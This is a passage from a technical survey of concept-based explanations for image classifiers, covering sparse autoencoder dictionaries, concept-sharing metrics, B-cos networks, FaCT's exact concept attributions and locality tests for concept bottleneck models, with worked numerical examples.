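Intervening on a network's activations can provide that evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions, from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding, for an activation pattern to represent a property such as "striped". The pattern must carry information about stripes. Removing that information must make the network worse at a task that depends on it, such as recognising zebras. Inserting the pattern into the activation for a plain horse should make the network more likely to treat the horse as striped. The first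 condition requires a property that someone can label, but researchers can adapt the other two to an unnamed direction by removing or adding the direction and recording how the output changes.

Teaching and prediction test what a person or another network has learned. Teaching is the more practical test because it measures whether the learner improves at a task, but it needs a comparison with equally good examples chosen without the concept. Prediction is more specific because the learner has to identify where the concept applies.

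For a chess concept, researchers could combine all of these. They could teach one group of players with prototypes and a comparison group with other positions from AlphaZero's games. They could then strengthen the concept's direction inside the network and ask both groups how the network's preferred move will change. If the players who studied the prototypes predicted the changes better, this would be good evidence that AlphaZero uses the concept and that people have learned it, even if nobody could put it into words.

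## One dictionary of concepts for all classes (2024 to 2025)

Separate concept banks for each class don't show which of their directions represent the same concept. Starting in 2024, several groups instead used sparse autoencoders to extract a single dictionary from photographs of all classes. Any direction in such a dictionary can be active in any class, so researchers can measure how widely classes share a concept.

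### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of concept amounts z, and the decoder turns those amounts back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_dec are the concept directions, so the decoder computes the same kind of weighted sum as NMF. In the original design, training adjusts both matrices to minimise:

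‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sum of the amounts

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a penalty that pushes most amounts to zero.

Suppose the encoder gives the school bus from the first section 2 units of wheel, 3 of yellow, 0.4 of red and 0.1 of fur. The TopK rule, described in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), keeps the k largest amounts and sets the others to 0. With k = 2, only wheel and yellow remain, and they give the reconstruction (4, 3, 5), with a squared error of 0.09.

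The penalty makes training favour amounts that are too small. With λ = 1, the total loss for 2 units of wheel and 3 of yellow is 0.09 + 5 = 5.09. Lowering both amounts by 0.2 worsens the fit but reduces the total to 0.45 + 4.6 = 5.05. TopK avoids this by replacing the penalty, but it allows a patch of plain sky as many concepts as a patch of a crowded street.

### Why large dictionaries became practical

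Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write in *Archetypal SAE* that the main advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they can learn from small batches of data, like any other neural network. The usual algorithms for clustering and NMF aren't designed to do this. They ran the vision transformer DINOv2 on ImageNet, which produced over 250 million patch tokens, and treated each token as a separate example. A TopK autoencoder with 2,000 directions reproduced 89.5 per cent of the variation in these activations, compared with 67.4 per cent for the better of two NMF variants. The autoencoder also estimates the concepts in a new image in a single step, whereas CRAFT has to solve an optimisation problem.

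Class banks typically contain 10 to 25 directions. PatchSAE, the autoencoder introduced in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, has 49,152 directions for a layer with 768 numbers per token. On average, about 149 of these directions are active for each token, well above the 32-concept limit for a readable explanation.

### Measuring how many classes share a concept

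The PatchSAE researchers measured sharing with concept-label entropy, which they credit to earlier work by Hugo Fry. For each concept, they collected the images that activate it most and added up the activation by class. If p is a class's share of the total, then:

entropy = −sum over classes of p × ln p

A concept whose activity is split 50, 25 and 25 per cent over three classes has an entropy of 0.5 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.04. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally active classes.

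| Where the concept is active | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| One class only | 0 | 1 |
| Three classes (50, 25 and 25%) | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 classes equally | 6.9 | 1,000 |

PatchSAE's dictionary came from CLIP's vision transformer and contained both class-specific and shared concepts. Among the interpretable directions, those with low entropy tended to represent something specific, such as a single class, while those with higher entropy represented things like a shared visual style.

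A high entropy score can indicate noise, since many rare, weakly active directions had high entropy and no recognisable meaning. The number of images also limits the score, so ten images can give at most ln 10, or about 2.3. Entropy also doesn't measure how closely the classes are related, so a "dog" direction active in 50 breeds could score the same as a "blue" direction active in 50 unrelated classes. To separate such cases, the researchers also calculated how far apart the classes were in ImageNet's list, which reflects a hierarchy of meanings.

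Finally, entropy measures where a concept is active, not whether it affects the logits, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured directly in FaCT.

### How CLIP adapts to new tasks

The PatchSAE paper tested how removing concepts affects CLIP's predictions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with the text of each class name. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 68.3 per cent with the real activations, 64.8 per cent with PatchSAE's reconstructions in their place, and 0.1 per cent, which is chance, with every concept switched off.

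Removing the concepts most often active in each class reduced accuracy sharply, while removing those most often active across the whole data set had little effect. A concept present in nearly every class does little to tell classes apart, so it can matter little to the decision. The experiment provides less evidence about concepts shared by only a few classes, because these can be among the most often active in each of those classes.

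The researchers then compared CLIP with a version adapted by MaPLe, a method that leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds a few trainable tokens to its input. They counted how many of each class's most active concepts stayed highly active after adaptation, and how many were new. These are the results for three of the 11 data sets, on the classes used for adaptation:

| Data set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Concepts kept per class | New concepts per class |
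|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.8 | 0.01 |
| Textures | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| Satellite images | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.9 | 4.1 |

For flowers, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the most active concepts barely changed. The researchers conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes, with satellite images as the main exception. Accuracy on flower species left out of the adaptation fell slightly, from 69.3 to 68.4 per cent, which fits this explanation.

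This comparison needs one dictionary for both versions of the network, because two separately fitted dictionaries would have no directions in common. But the dictionary came from the original CLIP, so it could miss a concept that only the adapted version has. MaPLe also changes very little inside the network. Retraining all the weights might create more new concepts, but the researchers didn't test this.

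### Finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

The concept bottleneck models described earlier begin with a list of named concepts. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) found the concepts first and named them afterwards. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 directions on CLIP's final image features, using a general collection of web images and no labels. CLIP represents images and texts in the same space, so they could name each direction after the closest of 20,000 common English words.

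They then froze the dictionary and, for each of four data sets, trained a linear classifier on the concept amounts. The table compares the results with those of a linear classifier trained on CLIP's raw features and those of the best of the earlier bottleneck models, which used a separate concept list for each data set.

| Data set | Raw features | Shared dictionary | Best earlier bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
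| ImageNet | 73.3% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 53.4% | 53.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 69.1% |

A single dictionary learned without reference to any of these classes was about as useful as concept lists written for each task. This is good evidence that accurate classification doesn't require class-specific concepts, at least with features as general as CLIP's.

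The names are less reliable than the directions. The 22 people surveyed found the autoencoder's concepts more coherent than CLIP's individual channels, but concepts whose direction was far from any word often had no recognisable theme. Names also depend on the vocabulary. Two directions were called "bridge" until Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, which gave each direction the right name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. Naming concepts after finding them therefore still involves human alignment, but a bad name doesn't change the concept or the prediction.

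Naming the concepts a classifier uses helps people correct it. On a data set whose training images always showed landbirds over land and waterbirds over water, Rao and colleagues limited the classifier to five concepts per class. The waterbird concepts were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Keeping only the bird concepts for both classes raised accuracy from 57.5 to 71.3 per cent for waterbirds on land, and from 82.8 to 89.4 per cent overall. The dictionary had few finer concepts, such as parts of a bird's body, which the researchers attribute to the size and type of the training data.

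### Finding bias in a data set

About 75 per cent of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback turtles show a beach, and only 15 per cent were taken underwater. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) finds such patterns automatically, using a shared dictionary of concepts from CLIP.

For each class, they first separate target concepts, which are needed to recognise the class, from context. They hide the area where a concept is active and measure how well the rest of the image matches the class name, then do the same with only that area visible:

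alignment = ½ × (match of whole image ÷ match without concept + match of concept alone ÷ match of whole image)

Suppose a turtle photograph matches "sea turtle" with a score of 0.28. If the score is 0.24 with the turtle hidden and 0.27 with only the turtle visible, the turtle's alignment is 1.07. If the score stays at 0.28 with the beach hidden and is 0.20 with only the beach visible, the beach's alignment is 0.86. These figures are invented, but the alignments are close to the actual averages of 1.01 for target concepts and 0.87 for context concepts. ConceptScope counts a context concept as a bias if it is unusually strong in the class compared with the other context concepts. It found an average of 2.45 biases per class, such as necklaces for "mannequin" and New York City for "ice skating rink".

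A class bank for turtles could also contain a beach, but a shared dictionary lets researchers look up the same concept in other classes. One test used NICO++, a data set in which each class mostly appears in its own type of setting. If cars usually appear in snow and dogs on grass, for example, the task is to find the dogs in snow. This requires a snow concept that also works on dogs, and a bank made from car photographs might contain only "car in snow".

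For each setting, Choi and Lim retrieved the ten images with the highest activation. Depending on how strongly class and setting were linked, 72.9 to 74.0 per cent of these images were correct, compared with 60.0 to 66.7 per cent for the best earlier method. The earlier methods searched for a classifier's mistakes, so this isn't a direct comparison of shared dictionaries with class banks. On two easier data sets, ConceptScope and two of the earlier methods all scored 100 per cent.

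ConceptScope describes the photographs as CLIP represents them, so another classifier might ignore the beach. To check, Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's test photographs by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak. Across 34 classifiers, accuracy was highest when both were strong and lower when only the target was strong. This suggests that the classifiers benefit from the biased context, although photographs in unusual settings may also be harder for other reasons.

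### Directions that are never or rarely useful

Some directions in large dictionaries go unused. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) calls a direction dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens. It adds a loss that trains dead directions to reproduce whatever the active ones have missed, and this revived almost all of them.

Choi and Lim kept only 3,103 of their 32,768 directions (9 per cent). They discarded directions that were never strongly active and those that were active in too many images to have a clear meaning. The second filter is a risk when studying shared concepts because it may remove the most widely shared ones.

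### Different dictionaries from the same data

A more serious problem is that repeating the training can produce different concepts. Fel and colleagues trained the same autoencoder four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They paired the directions from different runs as closely as possible and calculated the average cosine similarity between them. The average was 0.54 for the TopK autoencoder on DINOv2 and about 0.93 for the two NMF variants.

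An average score near 0.5 could mean that roughly half the concepts survived and the rest are new, which is how they interpret it, or that every direction turned by 57 degrees. Either way, a finding such as "the network has a shared wheel concept" needs checking in more than one run.

Their solution, the archetypal SAE, requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. Random starting points matter less because directions can't end up in regions without data. Averaging over 250 million tokens is impractical, so they use 32,000 cluster centres and allow small deviations from the averages. The relaxed version scored 0.93 for stability and reproduced 89.3 per cent of the variation, almost the same as TopK.

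A stable method could still return the same wrong dictionary every time, so Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether single concepts could detect each object. The relaxed version was right 94 per cent of the time on DINOv2, compared with 81 per cent for TopK. Another of their tests checks whether the dictionary has a direction close to each class's weights in the last layer. This test is less suitable for shared dictionaries because it rewards having one concept per class.

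### Replacing the encoder

In October 2026, *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the instability to the encoder. The encoder's single-step estimates of the amounts are inaccurate, and training then adjusts the directions to fit them. The paper's method, ConSDL, removes the encoder and solves for the best amounts for each activation separately, as CRAFT does for a new photograph. It then recalculates the amounts without the sparsity penalty, which corrects the shrinkage described above. It also penalises similar directions that are active together.

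On artificial data with a known dictionary, ConSDL recovered the directions and amounts almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where the autoencoders failed. On two vision models and two small language models, its directions had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, and its amounts had an average correlation of 0.78. These are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent above the average of six autoencoder designs, but only 1.9 and 13.3 per cent above the best design on each measure. The six designs didn't include the archetypal SAE, so it is unclear whether that or ConSDL works better.

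The experiments also show a weakness in the consistency measure, which is that near-duplicate directions can raise a dictionary's score. Without the penalty on similar directions, ConSDL's score on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 directions were near-duplicates.

ConSDL is also slower than TopK. For the largest CLIP dictionary, training took about 10 times as long per token, and analysing new activations took about 23 times as long. Choi and colleagues haven't tested ConSDL on models with billions of parameters.

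### Concepts that split in larger dictionaries

The size of the dictionary can affect which concepts it contains. With 3,072 directions for CLIP, ConSDL found one for "Golden Retriever", and with 12,288 it found six related ones, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Any two of the six shared between 32 and 50 per cent of the images in which either was active. Two standard autoencoders kept nearly the same retriever direction at both sizes.

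Choi and colleagues present the finer concepts as an advantage, which they are for a reader who wants detail, but splitting a shared concept can make it look class-specific. For example, a single wheel direction that is equally active in buses, vans, cars and bicycles has an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39. If a larger dictionary replaces it with a separate wheel direction for each vehicle, all four have an entropy of 0, even though the network hasn't changed.

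## A classifier that traces shared concepts exactly (2025)

With a shared dictionary, researchers can see that a wheel concept is active in both buses and vans, but they still have to estimate how much it adds to each logit. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoided this estimate by building the dictionary into the classifier. Their model, FaCT (short for "faithful concept traces"), classifies images from concept amounts alone. It also drops all three assumptions, since all classes use one dictionary, concepts can have any spatial extent, and training uses no list of human categories.

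FaCT combines a sparse autoencoder with a type of layer called B-cos, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in *B-cos Networks* (2022).

### Layers whose weights depend on the input

An ordinary unit in a network multiplies its input x by fixed weights w. The result equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1 (written ŵ) and lets the cosine count more than once:

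output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

The number B sets how strongly a poor match reduces the output, and most of the published networks use B = 2. Suppose B = 2 and ŵ = (1, 0). The input (5, 0) points in the same direction as ŵ, so the output is 5. The input (3, 4) has the same length, but its dot product with ŵ is 3 and its cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

The second result is also (0.6, 0) · (3, 4). The unit has in effect applied the weights (0.6, 0) to this input, and it would apply different ones to another input. A whole layer therefore computes M(x) x, where the matrix M(x) depends on the input. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives a single matrix for the whole network:

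logits = M(image) × image

For any one image, each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, and each pixel contributes its weight times its value. A black pixel would normally have the value zero and contribute nothing, so B-cos networks also receive the inverse of each colour channel.

Ordinary ReLU networks without biases have a similar summary, because ReLU multiplies each number by either 1 or 0. But Böhle and colleagues point out that people usually can't make sense of the resulting weights. A B-cos unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when the weights and the input point in the same direction. Training for high logits on the correct class therefore pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. The weights for an image, displayed as colours, often resemble the object in it.

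The follow-up paper, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* by Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), tested these explanations on grids of nine photographs from different classes. An explanation of one class's logit should highlight the photograph of that class. With a B-cos ResNet-50, 90.2 per cent of the positive contributions fell in that photograph. Integrated Gradients, a popular post-hoc method, reached about 27 per cent on an ordinary ResNet-50. Spreading the contributions evenly would give 11 per cent.

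### Why the biases have to go

Most networks also add fixed numbers, called biases, after multiplying by the weights. The logits are then:

logits = M(image) × image + b(image)

The last term does not belong to any pixel. If it supplied 2 points of a logit of 8, the pixel contributions would add up to 6 and leave the other 2 unexplained. The term can also affect which class gets the highest logit. Böhle and colleagues found that biases made up most of the difference between the two highest logits in small networks with either of two common kinds of normalisation layer. They therefore removed the biases from every layer of their convolutional networks, including the normalisation layers.

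Some networks then learned a substitute, using the edges of the image to add a positive amount to every class's logit and features of the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. The explanations correctly highlighted the edges but were hard to read. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training targets so that a wrong class only needs a logit near zero.

After computing the logits, the network uses one more fixed number to convert them into probabilities. This number is the same for every class, so it can't change their ranking.

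Vision transformers are a more serious exception. They add a learned vector to each patch token to mark its position, and Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that part of the output comes from these vectors rather than the pixels. The transformer version of FaCT uses one of the networks they released, so its pixel sums are presumably incomplete too. Its concept sums shouldn't be affected, because the position vectors are added before the concepts are computed.

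### The two sums

FaCT places a TopK autoencoder after one of the B-cos layers. At each position, it computes concept amounts z and a reconstruction x̂ from the activation x, without any biases:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x))

x̂ = W_dec z

The later layers receive x̂ instead of x. They are B-cos layers, so together they multiply x̂ by a matrix that depends on x̂. Let m be the row of this matrix for "school bus", and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the concept directions. At a single position:

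logit = m · x̂

= m · (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)

= z₁(m · d₁) + z₂(m · d₂) + …

Each term is one concept's contribution to the logit. With several positions, each position has its own m and z, and a concept's total contribution is the sum of its terms over all positions. A bias in the decoder or a later layer would add a term that belongs to no concept.

The second sum starts from the image. The earlier layers multiply the image by a matrix N that depends on the image, so x = N × image. If a concept is among those that TopK keeps, its amount is its encoder weights wᵢ times the activation:

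zᵢ = wᵢ · x = wᵢ · (N × image)

This is again a weighted sum of pixel values, so the pixel contributions add up to the concept's amount. A bias in the encoder would likewise keep them from adding up to that amount. The concept's attribution map shows these contributions, so FaCT doesn't need to enlarge a coarse activation map and assume that it lines up with the image.

The same substitution works between two layers that each have a dictionary. In a photograph of a school bus, a "curve" concept from an early layer supplied 2.9 per cent of the activation of a "wheel" concept in a later layer, and an early "yellow" concept supplied 4.3 per cent of the "school bus" logit. The wheel concept is also active on images of moving vans, jeeps, fire engines and golf carts.

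FaCT's autoencoder still makes reconstruction errors. In the first section's example, the concept contributions added up to 8, while the network's real logit was 7.9. FaCT passes only the reconstruction to its later layers, so the real logit would be 8. The error no longer makes the explanation wrong, but it changes the model's behaviour and can reduce its accuracy.

### Several ways to divide a logit

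An exact sum is not necessarily the only one. Suppose the reconstructed bus activation, (4, 3, 5), goes into a single B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights in the direction (1, 0.5, 0.5). The cosine is 0.92 and the logit is 6.03. Here are three ways to measure what wheel and yellow add:

| Concept | FaCT's contribution | Gradient × amount | Fall in the logit if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3.77 | 4.40 | 4.62 |
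| Yellow | 2.26 | 1.63 | 2.31 |
| Total | 6.03 | 6.03 | 6.93 |

The middle column multiplies each amount by how fast the logit rises with it. These numbers also add up to the logit exactly, because doubling the input of a B-cos unit doubles its output. So an exact sum can't show that FaCT's division is the right one. The argument for FaCT's division is that it uses the weights the network effectively applied to this image.

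Those weights depend on the concepts. Removing wheel lowers the logit by more than wheel's contribution because it also lowers the cosine, which reduces what yellow adds. In a transformer, a concept can also influence which positions the network attends to, and FaCT treats the resulting attention weights as part of the matrix. A contribution is an exact share of the logit in one particular calculation, but removing the concept may change the logit by a different amount.

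### Accuracy

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used released B-cos versions of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and a small vision transformer. They kept the networks' weights fixed and trained autoencoders with 8,192 or 16,384 directions on their ImageNet activations. The selected autoencoders allow 16 or 32 active concepts per position, or 64 in one early transformer layer. Adding the autoencoder hardly slows the network. DenseNet-121 processed 50,000 images in 104 seconds without it and in 108 to 112 seconds with it.

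In every reported combination of network and layer, FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 per cent below that of the same B-cos network without an autoencoder. Böhle and colleagues found that convolutional B-cos networks were themselves 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones with a standard training schedule, and 1.4 to 5.0 points less accurate with a longer one. Switching from an ordinary classifier to FaCT can therefore reduce accuracy by more than 3 per cent, though some of the difference may come from training recipes that researchers had tuned for the ordinary networks.

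The limit of 16 or 32 concepts applies to each position, so a full explanation can include many more and take more effort to read. A 7 by 7 grid with 16 concepts per position could involve up to 784 different concepts. The researchers report that far fewer account for 80 per cent of the positive contributions to a single logit, so a reader can shorten the list. The shortened list no longer adds up exactly to the logit, but the reader can see how much is missing.

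### Concepts of different reach and size

The researchers used concept-label entropy, from the PatchSAE study, to measure how widely classes share a concept. They found that sharing varied widely even in the last layers. A "fox head" concept was active in only two classes, "animal eyes" in many species, and "fur" and "white shirt" across a large variety of classes. In DenseNet-121, an earlier layer had a larger proportion of widely shared concepts.

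Some concepts did belong mainly to one class, such as "ping-pong ball" and the brown fur of Saint Bernards. The assumption of class-specificity therefore holds for only some concepts, and a method that doesn't make it can find both kinds. On the CUB bird photographs, FaCT also found heads, beaks, legs and tails that several species share, with an accuracy loss of less than 1 per cent.

The researchers measured a concept's spatial extent by counting how many pixels, starting with the strongest, it takes to cover 80 per cent of the concept's positive attribution. If four pixels contributed 5, 3, 1 and 1, for example, the first two would cover 80 per cent, so the size would be 2. They averaged this size over the images.

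Concept sizes varied widely in both early and late layers. Small concepts included fox heads, animal eyes and bicycle helmets, while larger ones included fur, a wooden texture and bathroom tiles. Some concepts were scene-like, such as a shoreline.

This is good evidence against a fixed size, but weaker evidence that networks use concepts requiring a large area. FaCT adds up a concept's activation over all positions before tracing it to the pixels. Fur that covers half the photograph will therefore get a large size even if each position responds only to a small patch of hair, which a crop could show. A shoreline is a more convincing example, because a small piece of it may contain only sand or only water. Researchers could separate the two cases by measuring the size for one position at a time.

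### Deleting concepts

To test the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues set concepts to zero in order of importance on 400 photographs from 50 classes. They compared three ways of ranking the concepts: by FaCT's contributions, by the Sobol indices that CRAFT uses, and by Saliency, the gradient of the logit with respect to a concept.

With FaCT's ranking, both the logit and the accuracy fell fastest, especially in earlier layers. But the other two methods were at a disadvantage. CRAFT normally uses 32 sets of random multipliers for its Sobol indices. Because there were thousands of concepts, the researchers used only four, which still required more than 32,000 runs per image. With enough computation, Sobol indices might have ranked concepts at least as well as FaCT. Saliency measures how fast the logit changes with a concept, regardless of how much of the concept is present. Multiplying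 it by that amount, as in the middle column of the table above, would have been a stronger alternative.

In the earlier layers, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. The researchers traced this to a small set of concepts that are active on every image. They suspect that these represent an average activation, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction because it has no bias. The autoencoder seems to use these concepts in place of the biases that the researchers removed, much as some networks used image edges. Part of a logit then comes from concepts that carry little information about the particular image, although they are at least included in the sum.

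When the researchers repeated the test without deleting these concepts, the collapse no longer occurred. FaCT's ranking still worked best, so its advantage doesn't depend on them.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) object to deletion tests more generally. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, they argue that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and can produce activations unlike any the network normally receives. The network's response to these activations may reveal little about how it works on real images.

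The objection is weaker for most of FaCT's concepts, because a typical concept is already zero at most positions. It is stronger for the concepts that are always active, because the network never runs without them and the collapse after deleting them may partly reflect the unusual activations that result. Deleting many ordinary concepts together could also create unusual activations, so the start of each deletion curve is more informative than the end.

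Kumar and Ahuja also write that models with built-in explanations don't need a separate faithfulness check. This is true of FaCT's sums, which follow from the architecture. But the sums don't show which concepts would matter most if they were removed, so the deletion test is still useful.

### What the user study compared

In the user study, 38 volunteers rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent concepts were. The researchers randomly chose 100 early and 100 late concepts from the DenseNet-121 version of FaCT. For comparison, they chose 30 early and 30 late channels from the B-cos network without an autoencoder. Each question showed the ten images that most strongly activated a concept or channel.

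The volunteers found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels, in both early and late layers. However, single channels are easy to beat, since networks often spread a concept over several of them. The study didn't include CRAFT, ACE or any other method that searches for concept directions. It therefore supports using a sparse autoencoder but doesn't show that people understand shared concepts better than class-specific ones. The volunteers also only rated the concepts, whereas participants in the study of CRAFT had to use them to predict the network's output.

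A second comparison tested the attribution maps by showing each FaCT concept to one group with maps and to another without. The maps raised the ratings of early concepts by about half a point on average. This makes sense for simple patterns, since ten photographs of different objects may have no obvious theme until the maps highlight an upward curve in each one.

The largest individual gains are less reliable. The slides by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show one concept rising from 1.8 to 4.3 and another from 2.0 to 5.0, but with 38 people in ten groups, only about four people rated each version. The paper's graph also covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without maps. This selection exaggerates the improvement, because some of these concepts probably scored low by chance and would have scored higher with a different group even without maps.

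### A basketball game classified as volleyball

ACE found that jerseys were the most important concept for "basketball", but it couldn't show whether they also counted towards other sports. FaCT can show this. In one example, the DenseNet-121 version classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, with a logit of 3.7 for volleyball and 3.0 for basketball. Ordinary attribution maps for the two logits didn't make the reason clear.

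The researchers compared the 12 concepts that contributed most to each logit and selected six. Four of them contributed to both logits: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. Together, they made up about a quarter of the positive contributions to each logit. Of the other two, one contributed to volleyball and the other to basketball. The images that most strongly activated the jersey concept came from both sports, which supports the view that the network uses a single concept for both.

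The shared concepts explain why both logits were high, but not why volleyball won. Percentages can't settle that, because each is a share of a different total. A better explanation would subtract the two sums, concept by concept:

volleyball logit − basketball logit = 3.7 − 3.0 = 0.7

If jerseys contributed 0.3 to volleyball and 0.2 to basketball, they would account for 0.1 of the gap. The differences for all concepts would add up to exactly the full gap of 0.7. Böhle and colleagues already use this subtraction for pixels, and FaCT's shared dictionary also makes it possible for concepts.

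The researchers also explained the photograph with CRAFT, using an ordinary ResNet-50. CRAFT produced one list of concepts for basketball and another for volleyball. Both lists were easy to understand, and both seemed to include the floor of the court. But the two floor concepts came from separate factorisations, so the explanation doesn't link them. Because the two methods explained different networks, the example compares the kinds of explanation they can produce, not their accuracy.

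Readers also have to interpret FaCT's concepts themselves. The researchers tested automatic naming with CLIP-Dissect, which matches each concept to a word that CLIP responds to on similar images. Even after they picked the best of the top three words, the concept showing a person in a sports shirt was named "rugby" and the one showing limbs was named "flexible". The two concepts that separated the classes were named "volleyball" and "basketball". If these names are right, part of the explanation is nearly circular, because it attributes the volleyball logit to a volleyball concept. Tracing that concept back to an earlier layer could be more useful.

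### Explaining other networks

The exact sums apply only to networks built in this way. Adding FaCT's autoencoder to an ordinary classifier wouldn't make the contributions add up, because the classifier's biases would remain. *B-cosification* (2024) partly solves this by converting an existing network. It removes the biases, or gradually shrinks them, and raises B while fine-tuning the weights. This avoids training from scratch, but the exact explanation then describes the converted network, which may make some decisions for different reasons than the original did.

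The dictionary has a similar problem. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same DenseNet-121 layer with different limits on the number of active concepts, and compared the resulting directions using the stability score from *Archetypal SAE*. The scores were 0.76 for an early layer and 0.70 for a late one, where 1 means identical dictionaries. Each autoencoder creates a slightly different classifier with its own exact sums, so a finding that the model uses one jersey concept for two sports is certain only for the version the researchers examined.

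### Concepts that remain unreadable

FaCT's training does not require its concepts to be recognisable to people, and the volunteers gave some of them low ratings even when shown attribution maps. The model still uses these concepts, but because the concepts' contributions sum to each logit, researchers can measure how much of it comes from them.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open whether a model without such concepts could be equally accurate. They suggest training the network and the dictionary together while favouring interpretable concepts. This would reintroduce human alignment as a design choice. Any drop in accuracy would show roughly how much the unreadable concepts had contributed.

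## Concepts that are active away from their object (2024 to 2025)

FaCT traces each concept back to the pixels that produced it. Most explanations only show where a concept is active inside the network. The concept may not describe that part of the picture, although readers naturally assume it does. For example, a network can predict a concept called "tail colour" from a bird's head, or store information about a rabbit at the positions of the surrounding grass.

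### Testing whether named concepts use their own region

The 2024 paper *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* tests whether concept bottleneck models, which classify images from a list of predicted concepts, predict each concept from the right part of the image. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. It then measures how much the concept's score (between 0 and 1) changes in three situations.

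Locality leakage is the largest change that a search can cause by altering only pixels outside the concept's region. Locality intervention is the largest difference in score between an image and any other image in the data set with the same true label. Locality masking compares the average change when a black patch covers the concept's own region with the average change when it covers an unrelated concept's region.

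The simplest experiment used artificial images with up to eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so looking at one position could not help a network identify the shape at another. All the networks reached perfect accuracy, but leakage was at least 0.4 in every case and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. Deeper convolutional networks had more leakage even with the same number of parameters or the same receptive field. Fully connected networks showed no such pattern.

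Leakage is a harsh test, because the search may produce images unlike any the network would normally receive. The masking results are more informative:

| Images | Model | Change when own region is covered | Change when another region is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Bottleneck model | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds (CUB) | Bottleneck model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
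| Everyday scenes (COCO) | Bottleneck model | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On the shapes, the bottleneck model had the worst possible leakage, 1.0, but under masking it behaved almost as it should. The concept embedding model, a variant that represents each concept by a vector, had a lower leakage of 0.72 but reacted about equally to both masks. The researchers recommend such variants partly because of their lower leakage. The masking results for the shapes instead favor the bottleneck model, and the masking test is closer to the conditions in which a network would be used in practice.

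The bird results are the strongest evidence of a problem. Covering the relevant part of the bird changed the score barely more than covering an irrelevant part, and in one example the model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was no longer visible. The researchers suggest that it inferred the colour from the head or body.

Locality intervention fell when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for the photographs. On photographs, however, this measure doesn't isolate the effect of the surroundings, because two birds with black wings also differ in the wings themselves. Their scores may therefore differ even if the model uses only the wings.

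### How a network can predict a tail it cannot see

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect such shortcuts. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another, such as "white tail". It has s cues, such as "if the belly is white, the tail is white". Each cue applies to at least a share β of the images, and is wrong in at most a share α of the cases where it applies. The model checks the cues in turn, follows the first that applies, and answers "no white tail" if none does. According to the theorem:

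error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

If ten cues each apply to 30 per cent of images and are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the error bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.08, so the model would be right at least 92 per cent of the time without using any of the tail's pixels.

The proof multiplies probabilities as if the cues occurred independently, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. If the ten cues always occur together, 70 per cent of the images have none of them, rather than 3 per cent, and the error can be far above 0.08. Bird attributes tend to occur together, so the formula is unreliable for the data that motivates it. The underlying point, that a model can often predict one concept from others correlated with it, still holds.

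### Limiting what each concept can see

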